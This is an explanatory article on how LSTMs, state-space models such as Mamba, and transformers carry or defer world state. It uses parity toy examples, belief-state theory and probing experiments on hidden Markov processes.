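# Where sequence models keep the state of the world: carried state in LSTMs and state-space models, deferred computation in transformers

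## How do LSTMs, state-space models and transformers carry information forward?

A sequence model is a neural network that reads a series of tokens, such as words, pieces of words or moves in a game, and predicts the next one. At each position the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Large language models get most of their abilities from this training on a very large amount of text.

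Predicting well often takes facts that no single token contains. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned from nothing except lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data contained no board and no rules. Each token names a square, but whether a move is legal depends on whose discs lie where, and a single move can flip discs all along a row. To predict legal moves a network needs the board position, or some shortcut that does the same job. The board position is an example of a *world state*: the facts about the situation behind a sequence that fix what can come next. *State tracking* means keeping those facts correct as each new token changes them. (Sometimes the tokens leave the situation uncertain, and then the most a network can hold is a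 belief state, roughly a probability for each situation that might obtain.)

LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a design from the 1990s) and state-space models such as Mamba (2023) pass a fixed-size set of numbers, called the *recurrent state*, from each position in the sequence to the next. Later positions can't recover information that the state leaves out. A transformer (2017), the design behind most large language models, keeps vectors for every earlier position and can look back at them.

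### A lamp with a switch

A toy problem with a lamp illustrates the difference. The lamp is initially off. The token T toggles it, the token N does nothing, and the correct token after "?" is the lamp's current state, "on" or "off". In the string T N T T ?, the lamp turns on, stays on, turns off and turns on again, so the answer is "on".

The lamp is on exactly when the number of T's is odd, regardless of the N's or the order. Computer scientists call this problem *parity*, usually with 1s and 0s in place of T's and N's. Although it takes only one bit of memory, it is a hard case because changing any one symbol changes the answer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) calls it, in a sense, the most sensitive Boolean function.

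If T, N and "?" appear at random, whether the lamp is on or off matters for predicting the next token only right after a "?".

### One step of an LSTM

An LSTM layer carries two vectors from position to position, a cell state $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, give the update as

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, z_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\, \psi(c_t)$$

where the products are elementwise and $\psi$ is usually tanh, a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state survives. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of a candidate value $z_t$ goes in, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the cell shows up in the hidden state. Each gate lies between 0 and 1, and the layer computes it afresh from the current input $x_t$ and the previous hidden state, for example $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t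 + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$, with $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. The candidate has the same form with tanh in place of $\sigma$. Only the hidden state goes on to the layers above, a point that *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) makes explicit.

An LSTM can track the lamp with one cell, which a start token sets to −1 (off). On N and "?", the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell keeps its value. On T, the forget gate is 0 and the input gate is 1, so the cell takes the candidate value $z_t = \tanh(-10\,h_{t-1})$. With the output gate open, $h_{t-1}$ is about 0.76 when the lamp is on and −0.76 when it is off, so the candidate is very close to −1 if the lamp was on and +1 if it was off. Over the sequence T N T T ?, the cell's values are +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, and the output layer determines the lamp's state from the sign.

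The toggle works because the old hidden state passes through a nonlinear function before entering the new cell state. This nonlinearity also makes the LSTM slower, because step $t$ can't start until step $t-1$ has finished. Pöppel and colleagues count this among the LSTM's three main limitations.

### One step of a state-space model

A state-space model drops that nonlinearity. In the notation of Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, leaving out a term that sends the input straight to the output, one layer computes

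$$s_t = A_t\, s_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the recurrent state, $A_t$ determines how much of the old state persists, $B_t$ how the input enters, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. In earlier models of this family the matrices were the same at every position. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made them depend on the current input, so that a layer can keep some tokens and skip others. For $A_t$ the dependence runs through a step size $\Delta_t$, with $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $A$ a learned constant. A large $\Delta_t$ wipes the state and lets the current input in, while a $\Delta_t$ near zero preserves the state and ignores the input. In the simplest case, Gu and Dao prove, the update reduces to

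$$s_t = (1 - g_t)\, s_{t-1} + g_t\, x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(\mathrm{Linear}(x_t))$$

This looks a lot like an LSTM whose forget and input gates always sum to 1, except that $g_t$ depends only on $x_t$, while the LSTM's gates and candidate also depend on $h_{t-1}$.

For given inputs, each state in a state-space model is a linear function of the previous one. A chain of linear steps can be combined into a single linear step, which lets the hardware process many steps at once during training. The model applies nonlinear functions between layers. A higher layer's input already depends on earlier tokens, so that layer's $A_t$ can depend on them too.

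In theory, a state-space model can track the lamp even more easily. Let a start token set the state to −1 again, then let $A_t$ be −1 on T and 1 otherwise, with $B_t = 0$. The state flips its sign at every T and takes the same values as the LSTM's cell. But Mamba in its usual real-valued form can't use this solution, because $\exp(\Delta_t A)$ is always positive. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites a result that linear recurrent networks with only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity.

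Mamba also wraps the state-space update in a larger block. *MambaTG* (2026) describes a block that applies a linear map and then a short convolution, which mixes each position's vector with those of the few positions just before it. The block then applies the state-space update, a multiplicative gate and another linear map. Each block has its own recurrent state and passes its output to the next block. The convolution is a second memory that covers only the last few positions. Without it, Jiang's small Mamba networks scored 6.83 percentage points lower on parity.

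### One step of a transformer

A transformer gives each position a vector, the *residual stream*, which starts as an encoding of the token and usually of its place in the sequence. Each layer reads that vector and adds to it. In the notation of Nanda and colleagues, layer $l$ does this at position $t$:

$$x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_h \mathrm{Att}_h^{l}(x_t^{l}), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}})$$

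The MLP is a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time. Only the attention heads $\mathrm{Att}_h$ move information between positions. Each head turns the residual stream at every position $j$ into a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and the residual stream at the current position $t$ into a query $q_t$. Its output, following Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, is a weighted average of the values:

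$$a_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. The condition $j \le t$ is the causal mask. A position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones, since otherwise the network could simply copy the token it has to predict.

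When a transformer generates text, the software stores the old keys and values in a *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them for each new token. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) argues that a transformer is a recurrent network whose state has no size limit, and *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) likewise treats the cache as the model's memory state. That seems fair, but the cache is updated differently from the state of other recurrent models. Each token adds a key and a value in every layer and leaves the old entries unchanged, whereas an LSTM or a state-space model has to fit the new token into the same fixed-size state as everything before it.

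Two models that Wang and Reid compare illustrate the difference in memory size. Mamba-1 2.8B, a state-space model, has 64 blocks of width 2,560. At its standard settings (5,120 channels per block and 16 numbers per channel), its recurrent states hold about 5.2 million numbers in total, however long the text is. Pythia-2.8B, a transformer with 32 layers of the same width, adds 163,840 numbers to its cache with every token. The two memories are the same size after 32 tokens, and the transformer's is larger after that.

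In the lamp example, a transformer can look back at the tokens themselves when it reaches "?". A head that spreads its attention evenly over T N T T ?, with the value 1 for T and 0 for anything else, outputs the fraction of tokens that are T, which is 3/5. The transformer must then determine whether 3 is odd. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer by hand that does both steps, but every position in their network attends to the entire string, which a causal mask forbids.

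Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction that works with the mask. It needs attention only at the last position, and the only information it takes from earlier positions is which token is at each one. At the last position, the earlier layers compute numbers that encode how many 1s the string contains. A later head then puts nearly all its weight on the position whose index equals that count, and reads +1 if the index is even and −1 if it is odd. In the lamp example, the head at "?" would put nearly all its weight on position 3 and read −1, and the network would answer "on".

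| After token | T | N | T | T | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | on | on | off | on | on |
| LSTM cell state | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| State-space recurrent state (if $A_t$ can be −1) | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| What the transformer adds to its cache | T at 1 | N at 2 | T at 3 | T at 4 | ? at 5 |

This is *deferred computation*, in which the network works out a piece of world state only at the position that needs it. The recurrent designs can't do this because they can no longer read the T's when "?" arrives. Their state must already contain on or off, or something that determines it, such as a running count.

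The constructions prove that a transformer can defer the whole computation, but not that trained transformers do. Chiang and Cholak could not get transformers to learn parity from examples. Depth also matters. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every length. Flipping any symbol in a string of $n$ symbols changes its parity. For a function that a one-layer transformer can compute, the number of symbols whose flip changes the output grows on average only about as fast as $\sqrt{n}$.

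The transformer architecture doesn't force a model to defer computing the state. The residual stream at an early T could contain "on", and a head at the next position could fetch it. But each such transfer uses up a layer. OthelloGPT has 8 layers, while Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer updating the Othello board move by move would need 60, one for each move in the longest game.

### Where an observer can look

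Each design offers several places to look for the world state, and they are not interchangeable.

| Design | Place | What it contains | How it reaches later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Cell state $c_t$ | The layer's long-term memory | Directly, within the layer |
| LSTM | Hidden state $h_t$ | A gated, squashed copy of the cell state | Through the next step's gates and candidate |
| Mamba | Recurrent state $s_t$, one per block | A compressed form of the whole prefix | Directly, within the block |
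| Mamba | Convolution buffer, one per block | The last few inputs to the convolution | Directly, for a few steps |
| Mamba | Residual stream | The vector at the current position | Only through the state and buffer of later blocks |
| Transformer | Residual stream | The vector at the current position | Only through keys and values in later layers |
| Transformer | Keys and values | Projections of the residual stream, for every position so far | Directly, through attention |

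Wang and Reid describe Mamba's residual stream as local to the token, while the recurrent state compresses the prefix. A quantity can therefore be present in one and hard to find in the other. In both Mamba and the transformer, what the last layer adds to the residual stream can affect only the prediction at that position, because no later layer reads it. Finding the lamp's state in that final vector would therefore not show that the network carries it forward. Mamba might still carry it forward, since the last block's recurrent state passes to later positions, but an observer would have to examine that recurrent state to find out.

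Comparisons between designs can also go wrong when an experimenter records the wrong tensors or too few of them. A Mamba block returns its output and the residual stream as two tensors, and the stream after the block is their sum. Jiang warns that an experimenter who saves only the second tensor gets the stream from before the block's output is added. The relative error is 0.31 in the middle of the stack and over 0.90 at either end, and no error message appears. Hybrid models have more places to check. Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model, contains both Mamba-2 and attention layers, and Wang and Reid call their reading of it incomplete because they read its residual stream and recurrent states but not its key-value cache.

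### What a probe can and cannot tell

Researchers usually look for state inside a network with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a known quantity from the network's internal activations. For the lamp, a researcher would run a trained network on thousands of strings, record the vector $v$ at one place in the network after each token, and label it "on" or "off". A linear probe then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot v + b)$ gives the probability of "on", while the network stays frozen. The researcher judges the probe by its accuracy on new strings, where guessing gets about 50 percent. For Othello, Nanda and colleagues used a three-way version of this probe for each square of the board.

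Most researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful probe may compute the state itself. Given a transformer's whole cache, a large enough probe could count the T's and work out the lamp's state even if the network never computed it. A linear probe on the tokens alone would fail once there are two or more tokens, because no weighted sum of indicators for whether each token is a T separates odd counts from even ones. If a linear probe succeeds on the activations, the network has already done some nonlinear computation.

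The information a probe recovers may be present in the network only by accident. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from networks with random weights, and one in which probes recovered a property that was of no use for the network's task. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with its score on an untrained network or on scrambled labels.

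A low probe score is ambiguous too, because the model may encode the quantity in another form. On OthelloGPT, linear probes that classified discs as black or white reached only about 75 percent accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, reached more than 99 percent.

The deeper limitation is that a probe is separate from the network, so it shows only a correlation between activations and a property. Belinkov stresses that this leaves open whether the network uses the property in its predictions. Suppose the LSTM above had a second cell that toggled along with the first but whose outgoing weights were all zero. A probe could read the lamp's state perfectly from the second cell, yet deleting that cell would not change the network's predictions. To find out whether the network uses what a probe reads, an experimenter has to intervene,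 either by editing the activations and checking whether the predictions change accordingly, or by erasing every direction from which a linear probe can read the quantity and measuring how much worse the network does at its task.

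## What must the internal state contain if the predictions are good?

A mathematical argument can establish what any network of a given design must contain if it predicts perfectly, whereas probes test what a particular network contains. The argument relies on the sufficient statistic, an idea from statistics and control theory. It places a strong requirement on the recurrent state of LSTMs and state-space models, but almost no requirement on a transformer's residual stream at a single position.

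### Sufficient statistics and belief states

Write $X_{1:t}$ for the tokens up to position $t$ and $X_{t+1:T}$ for the rest of the sequence. A summary of the past $b_t = g(X_{1:t})$ is a *sufficient statistic* for the future if

$$P(X_{t+1:T} \mid b_t) = P(X_{t+1:T} \mid X_{1:t})$$

for every past that can occur. Someone who knows only $b_t$ can then predict the rest of the sequence as well as someone who has read all of the past. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, call any such summary a *belief state*. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, define it through sampling: a vector is a belief state for a prefix if some random procedure that receives only the vector can generate continuations with the right probabilities.

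The idea comes from engineers who controlled systems they could observe only in part, using a record of measurements that grew at every step. Teoh and colleagues trace it to Charlotte Striebel's *Sufficient statistics in the optimum control of stochastic systems* (1965). Also in 1965, Åström showed that a controller in the standard model needs only a probability for each possible state of the system, according to *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011). In *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1998), Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra gave an artificial agent this list of probabilities as its memory and called it the belief state. The agent needs the whole list, rather than only the most probable state, because it must also take its uncertainty into account, for instance when deciding whether to stop and read a map.

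The list of probabilities is the best-known example of a belief state in the general sense. It applies to a *hidden Markov model*, a process with a hidden state that changes at random, where the current hidden state alone fixes the chances of what the process emits and where it goes next. For anyone who knows the current hidden state $s$, the past is of no further use, so

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) = \sum_s P(\text{future} \mid s)\, P(s \mid \text{past})$$

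and the past matters only through the probabilities $P(s \mid \text{past})$.

### A belief update with numbers

Suppose that the tokens no longer record the lamp's switch, and the predictor receives only the readings of a noisy sensor. At each step, the lamp changes state with probability 0.1. The sensor reports 1 with probability 0.8 when the lamp is on and 0.2 when it is off.

Let $p$ be the probability that the lamp is on, initially 0.5. After a reading of 1, Bayes' rule gives

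$$p' = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.4}{0.5} = 0.8$$

The lamp may change before the next reading, which lowers the probability to $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. A second reading of 1 raises it to $0.592/0.644$, or about 0.92. The next reading in the table is 0.

| Reading | $p$ before the reading | $p$ after the reading | $p$ after a possible change | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
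|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The lamp is most likely on after either one or two 1s, but the chance of another 1 differs between the two cases. The most probable state is therefore not a sufficient statistic here, although the single number $p$ is.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the general update as

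$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the row of probabilities, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and the entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. For the sensor,

$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we start from (0.5, 0.5), the product is (0.37, 0.13). Dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26), the same result as the two steps above. We can also multiply the matrices for the whole string first and normalize once at the end, so a network that still has all the readings can defer this computation too.

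### The next token and the whole future

Standard training scores a network only on the next token. For the sensor, this doesn't change what the network's state must contain. The probability that the next reading is 1 is $0.2 + 0.6p$, where $p$ accounts for a possible change, so $p$ can be calculated from a perfect next-token prediction, and $p$ determines the probabilities of all later readings.

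For other processes, the next token reveals much less. Shai and colleagues describe a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point should give even odds for the next digit before seeing anything, after seeing 01 and after seeing 10. But the odds for the digit after next differ. After 01, the next digit must be the random one, so the digit after next is certainly 0. After 10, the digit after next is 1 with probability 3/4, and before the observer has seen anything, that probability is 1/2.

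Computational mechanics, which *What Is a Macrostate?* credits to Crutchfield and Young (1989) among others, makes the distinction exact by assigning two histories to the same *causal state* if and only if every possible future has the same probability after both. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, show how to find these states in stages. They first group histories that give the same probabilities for the next token, then split any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on.

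In the original lamp process, T, N and "?" appear at random, and each "?" is followed by the answer. Grouping histories by their next-token probabilities gives three classes: those that must be followed by "on", those that must be followed by "off", and all the others. Looking two tokens ahead splits the last class by whether the lamp is on or off, because the next two tokens might be "?" and its answer. Looking further ahead produces no more splits, so the lamp has four causal states. Teoh and colleagues call a process *k-observable* if the joint probabilities of the next $k$ tokens determine those of the whole future. The lamp is 2-observable and the sensor process is 1-observable.

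Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the memory a set of states requires by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the current state. If T, N and "?" are equally likely, the lamp's four causal states take 1.81 bits and the three next-token classes take 1.06. The next-token classes take 0.75 bits less because they omit whether the lamp is on or off, which is one bit, at the three quarters of positions where no answer is due.

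They also prove that causal states predict as well as the whole history does, and that any other set of states that predicts equally well can only subdivide them, apart from histories of probability zero. A state containing histories from two causal states would predict worse because it would mix two different distributions over futures, and the mixture is more uncertain than its parts are on average. The causal states are therefore the smallest sufficient statistic and can be computed from any other, so any sufficient statistic for the lamp determines whether it is on.

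### Why a recurrent network has to carry enough for the whole future

Let $S_t$ be everything that a recurrent network carries from position $t$ to the next position, in all its layers together. In an LSTM this means every cell state and hidden state, and in Mamba every block's recurrent state and convolution buffer. (Mamba's residual stream also takes the current token directly to the output, so for Mamba $S_t$ should include the token just read.) Two functions then describe the network:

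$$S_{t+1} = \varphi(S_t, x_{t+1}), \qquad q_t = O(S_t)$$

where $q_t$ is the predicted distribution for the next token. Suppose that $q_t$ is exactly right after every sequence that can occur. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=t}^{T-1} P(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k}) = \prod_{k=t}^{T-1} O(S_k)(x_{k+1})$$

The update function gives $S_{t+1}$ from $S_t$ and $x_{t+1}$, then $S_{t+2}$ from $S_{t+1}$ and $x_{t+2}$, and so on. The right-hand side therefore depends on the past only through $S_t$, so $S_t$ is a sufficient statistic for the whole future.

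Suppose one history leaves the lamp on, another leaves it off, and both lead to the same $S_t$. If "?" comes next in both cases, the network receives the same state and the same token, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of the histories. At every position, the state of a perfect LSTM or Mamba must therefore record whether the lamp is on, however far away the next question is.

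Teoh and colleagues prove a version of this result for transformers by backward induction from the end of the sequence. They have to assume that the transformer's final vector at one position, together with the next token, determines the final vector at the next position. A recurrent network's complete state has this property by construction.

Sinha and Mahajan (2024) give a close counterpart from control theory in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. They consider an agent that updates its memory from the old memory, its last action and the newest observation. If the memory and the current action suffice to predict the next observation, they also suffice to predict the next memory. Updating in this way guarantees nothing without good predictions. Their counterexample is a memory that holds only the last few observations. For the lamp, a ten-token window fails once ten N's in a row have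 pushed out every T.

### Why a transformer's vector at one position can contain less

The proof fails for a transformer's final residual stream because later positions never read it, so an update function from one final vector to the next need not exist.

Theorem 3 of *The Belief State Transformer* states that, for some distribution over sequences, a perfect next-token predictor can have a final vector that is not a belief state. Hu and colleagues describe this result as well known and prove it with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB.

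| Prefix | Final vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | (−1, −1) | A or B, with even odds |
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

No predictor can do better, since only the first token is uncertain. But the vector is the same after A as after B, even though A is followed by CA and B by CB. The predictor still gets the last token right because it can read the first token again when it computes the vector for AC or BC. A recurrent network whose complete state was the same after A and B would also have the same state after AC and BC, so it could only guess the last token.

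A transformer can treat the lamp in the same way. Its final vector at every T and N can be identical whether the lamp is on or off, because the next-token probabilities are the same in both cases. At "?" it can count the T's in its cache, as in the four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, and produce a vector for "on" or "off". A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so its layers might well run the same count at each T unless the attention heads respond specifically to "?". The theorem establishes only that a perfect predictor can leave the lamp's state out of the final vectors at T and N.

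Even if a network predicts several tokens at once, its internal state can leave out how those tokens depend on each other if it predicts each one separately. Hu and colleagues show this in their Theorem 4 with four equally likely sequences: DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The last two letters match after D and differ after S. In both cases, each of those letters is equally likely to be A or B, so a network can use the same vector after D and S and still predict each letter as well as possible, even though the vector doesn't record whether the letters match. Some training methods prevent this, including those that Hu and colleagues and Teoh and colleagues propose.

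### Information that is present but of no use

Trained transformers do not behave exactly like the predictor in Theorem 3. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a randomly initialized transformer with smooth activation functions will map any two different prompts to different final vectors with probability one, and that standard training preserves this property.

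The proof that two different prompts produce different final vectors with probability one treats the squared distance between the vectors as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. At least one choice of weights separates the prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere, and random initial weights avoid the zero set with probability one. Training preserves this result because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set without any. In billions of comparisons across six language models, no two prompts had the same vector.

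With unlimited precision, the final vector at a single position therefore identifies the whole prompt, so it is a sufficient statistic. This is consistent with Theorem 3, which concerns what perfect prediction requires, whatever the weights. A transformer's vectors for A and B could differ by an amount too small to affect any prediction. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct a prompt efficiently from the vectors at all its positions by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. They leave open the problem of doing so efficiently from the last vector alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to computation, since the vectors at all positions already determine the text.

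If an experimenter alters the complete state of a perfect LSTM so that "lamp on" and "lamp off" look the same, the network will give a wrong answer at some later "?". Making the same change to a transformer's final vector at a T does not affect any later answer.

The proof for recurrent networks also applies to a transformer's whole key-value cache, together with the current token, because each new position uses the cache and adds to it. The cache of a perfect transformer must therefore be sufficient, but this is trivial because the cache normally retains every token in some form. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* calls a full history a complete information state, and distinguishes it from summaries that are sufficient but often much smaller. A transcript of every T and N is sufficient to determine the lamp's state, even if no vector in the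 network represents "on".

### Limits of the argument

The proof assumes perfect predictions, but real networks make errors. A network that ignores the lamp and gives even odds at every question has a loss of one bit per question. If one token in a thousand is a "?", this adds only 0.001 bits per token to the average loss. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a network tracks something that rarely affects the next token. A recurrent network may also fail to learn a task at all. Hu and colleagues mention that training Mamba fails on star graphs, a puzzle in which several paths leave one point and the network must choose the one that leads to a given goal.

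A sufficient state also does not have to be small. Mamba-1 2.8B carries 5.2 million numbers, which at 16 bits each could in principle store about five million tokens word for word from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its fixed size alone therefore does not force it to replace a text of ordinary length with a compact description of the situation.

The world state may also be stored in a form that a linear probe cannot read. For example, a single number that counts the T's is enough to determine whether the lamp is on, but the lamp is off at 0, on at 1, off at 2 and on at 3, so no single threshold separates "on" from "off".

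Finally, the proof applies to all the layers together, not to each layer separately. For example, one layer might record the parity of the number of T's at even positions, and another the parity at odd positions. The lamp is on exactly when the two parities differ. In long random strings, a probe for the lamp's state on either layer alone would do no better than chance, even if the network answered every question correctly.

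## Do trained networks hold belief states, and where?

For most data, nobody can compute the correct belief state, so a probe has no labels to learn from. Researchers therefore train small networks on sequences from a hidden Markov model they choose. They can then use Bayes' rule to compute the correct belief state after every prefix, and use a linear probe to test whether the network's activations contain it.

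### Beliefs in a transformer's residual stream

Shai and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of work. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, and then emits a token. States 1, 2 and 3 emit A, B and C respectively with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

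Before seeing any tokens, an observer gives each state a probability of 1/3. After A the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), after AA it is about (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), and after AB it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Every new token moves the point by an amount that depends on where it was. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

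The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of 10 tokens. It was trained only to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map $b \approx Wa + c$ from the final residual stream $a$ to the correct beliefs $b$ across all 88,572 possible prefixes. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

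Several controls support this result. The fractal emerged gradually over training, so the architecture alone does not produce it. A map fitted on 20 percent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 percent. When the experimenters shuffled which belief went with which prefix, the regression mapped every point to the center of the triangle.

But Mess3 is an easy case in one respect, because the next-token probabilities determine the belief. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1, and the same formula holds for B and C with states 2 and 3. Any network that predicts well must therefore have the belief in its final vector in some form, so the only surprise is that the form is linear.

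The second process, RRXOR, is a harder test. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who joins at an unknown point can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Here the regression failed on the residual stream of every single layer, including the final one, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues concatenated the residual streams of all layers. Distances between beliefs in the fitted map followed the distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than the distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

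This agrees with the theorem that a transformer's final vector may omit information not needed to predict the next token. But the joined vector is also easier to fit, because it has at least 256 numbers and RRXOR allows fewer than 1,300 prefixes of up to 10 bits. Still, the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved, which the vector's length cannot explain.

A network does not have to store beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand in 2024, which predicts RRXOR perfectly without a linear representation of the belief. They also say that their trained networks contain the beliefs that Bayesian updating would produce, but that they did not test whether the networks carry out the updates.

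### How attention builds a belief

Bayes' rule works step by step, since each belief depends on the one before. A single attention layer cannot work this way, because it processes all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how one-layer transformers trained on variants of Mess3 get around this. They found that attention computes an approximation close to

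$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big( P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi \big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any token, and $P(S_d \mid z_s)$ is the belief about the current hidden state $S_d$ given only the token $z_s$ at position $s$. Each past token adds a correction that doesn't depend on the other tokens. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a token's correction is multiplied by $1 - 3x$ for every step into the past.

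One of their settings has $x = 0.15$ and a favored token with probability 0.6. For a run of A's, the two methods give these probabilities for state 1:

| Tokens so far | Sum of separate corrections | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A A | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| A A A | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| A repeated without end | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The sum becomes overconfident because it counts each A as if it were the only evidence. Under Bayes' rule, another A changes the belief less when the observer already expected it.

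The trained weights matched this description. The value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, that pointed toward the corners of a triangle. The attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and decayed as $(1-3x)^n$ for a token $n$ steps back. After attention, the residual stream contained the fractal that the sum predicts, which differs visibly from the Bayesian one. After the MLP, the stream contained the Bayesian fractal. The MLP acts on only one position at a time, so it must turn the first fractal into the second by stretching and compressing the space.

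Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most without using the correct beliefs, so the fitting procedure is unlikely to have created the patterns. However, the match after attention is closest when the favored token's probability is between 0.2 and 0.6, and it worsens gradually outside that range. The theory also predicts the wrong sign for the embeddings at the first two positions and does not explain how the MLP makes its correction.

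The theory correctly predicted when a network needs a second head. If $x$ is greater than 1/3, the factor $1-3x$ is negative. At $x = 0.5$, the process leaves its state at every step, so a token that indicates state 1 is evidence against state 1 one step later and evidence for it two steps later. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot reproduce this change of sign. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head networks formed an incomplete belief geometry and predicted worse. In two-head networks, the heads had value vectors that point in opposite directions, which solved the problem.

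These one-layer networks recompute the belief at each position from the tokens in the cache, without using the belief computed at the previous position. A recurrent network could compute the same sum by carrying it forward with the update $s_t = (1-3x)\,s_{t-1} + v(z_t)$, where $v(z_t)$ is the newest token's correction. For Mess3, it would need to carry only two numbers.

### A hidden state planted in ordinary-looking text

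Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and noted that for a board game or natural language, the full list of probabilities over hidden states would not fit in the residual stream. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a test closer to real text. A teacher language model wrote documents while the experimenters steered it according to a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. A student model then trained on the documents without access to the steering. The experimenters used 4,000 documents to fit a linear map from the student's residual stream to an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden variable, and tested the map on 1,000 more.

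The student's activations contained the belief, but in a noisier form than the ideal observer's. Most of this result may not require knowing how the hidden variable changes. A control model that had seen the eight states equally often, but had not learned how one state constrains the next, came within about 0.08 of the student's $R^2$. After enough text from one state, the belief is close to certainty, so a model can approximate it by recognizing the current style. Only the gap of about 0.08 is evidence that the student combines the text with the rules of the hidden process.

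### The same beliefs in recurrent networks

In June 2024, Keenan Pepper reported in a hackathon project that recurrent networks also represent this belief geometry in their hidden states. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) then compared four designs on the same processes: a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler gated relative of the LSTM) and a recurrent network without gates.

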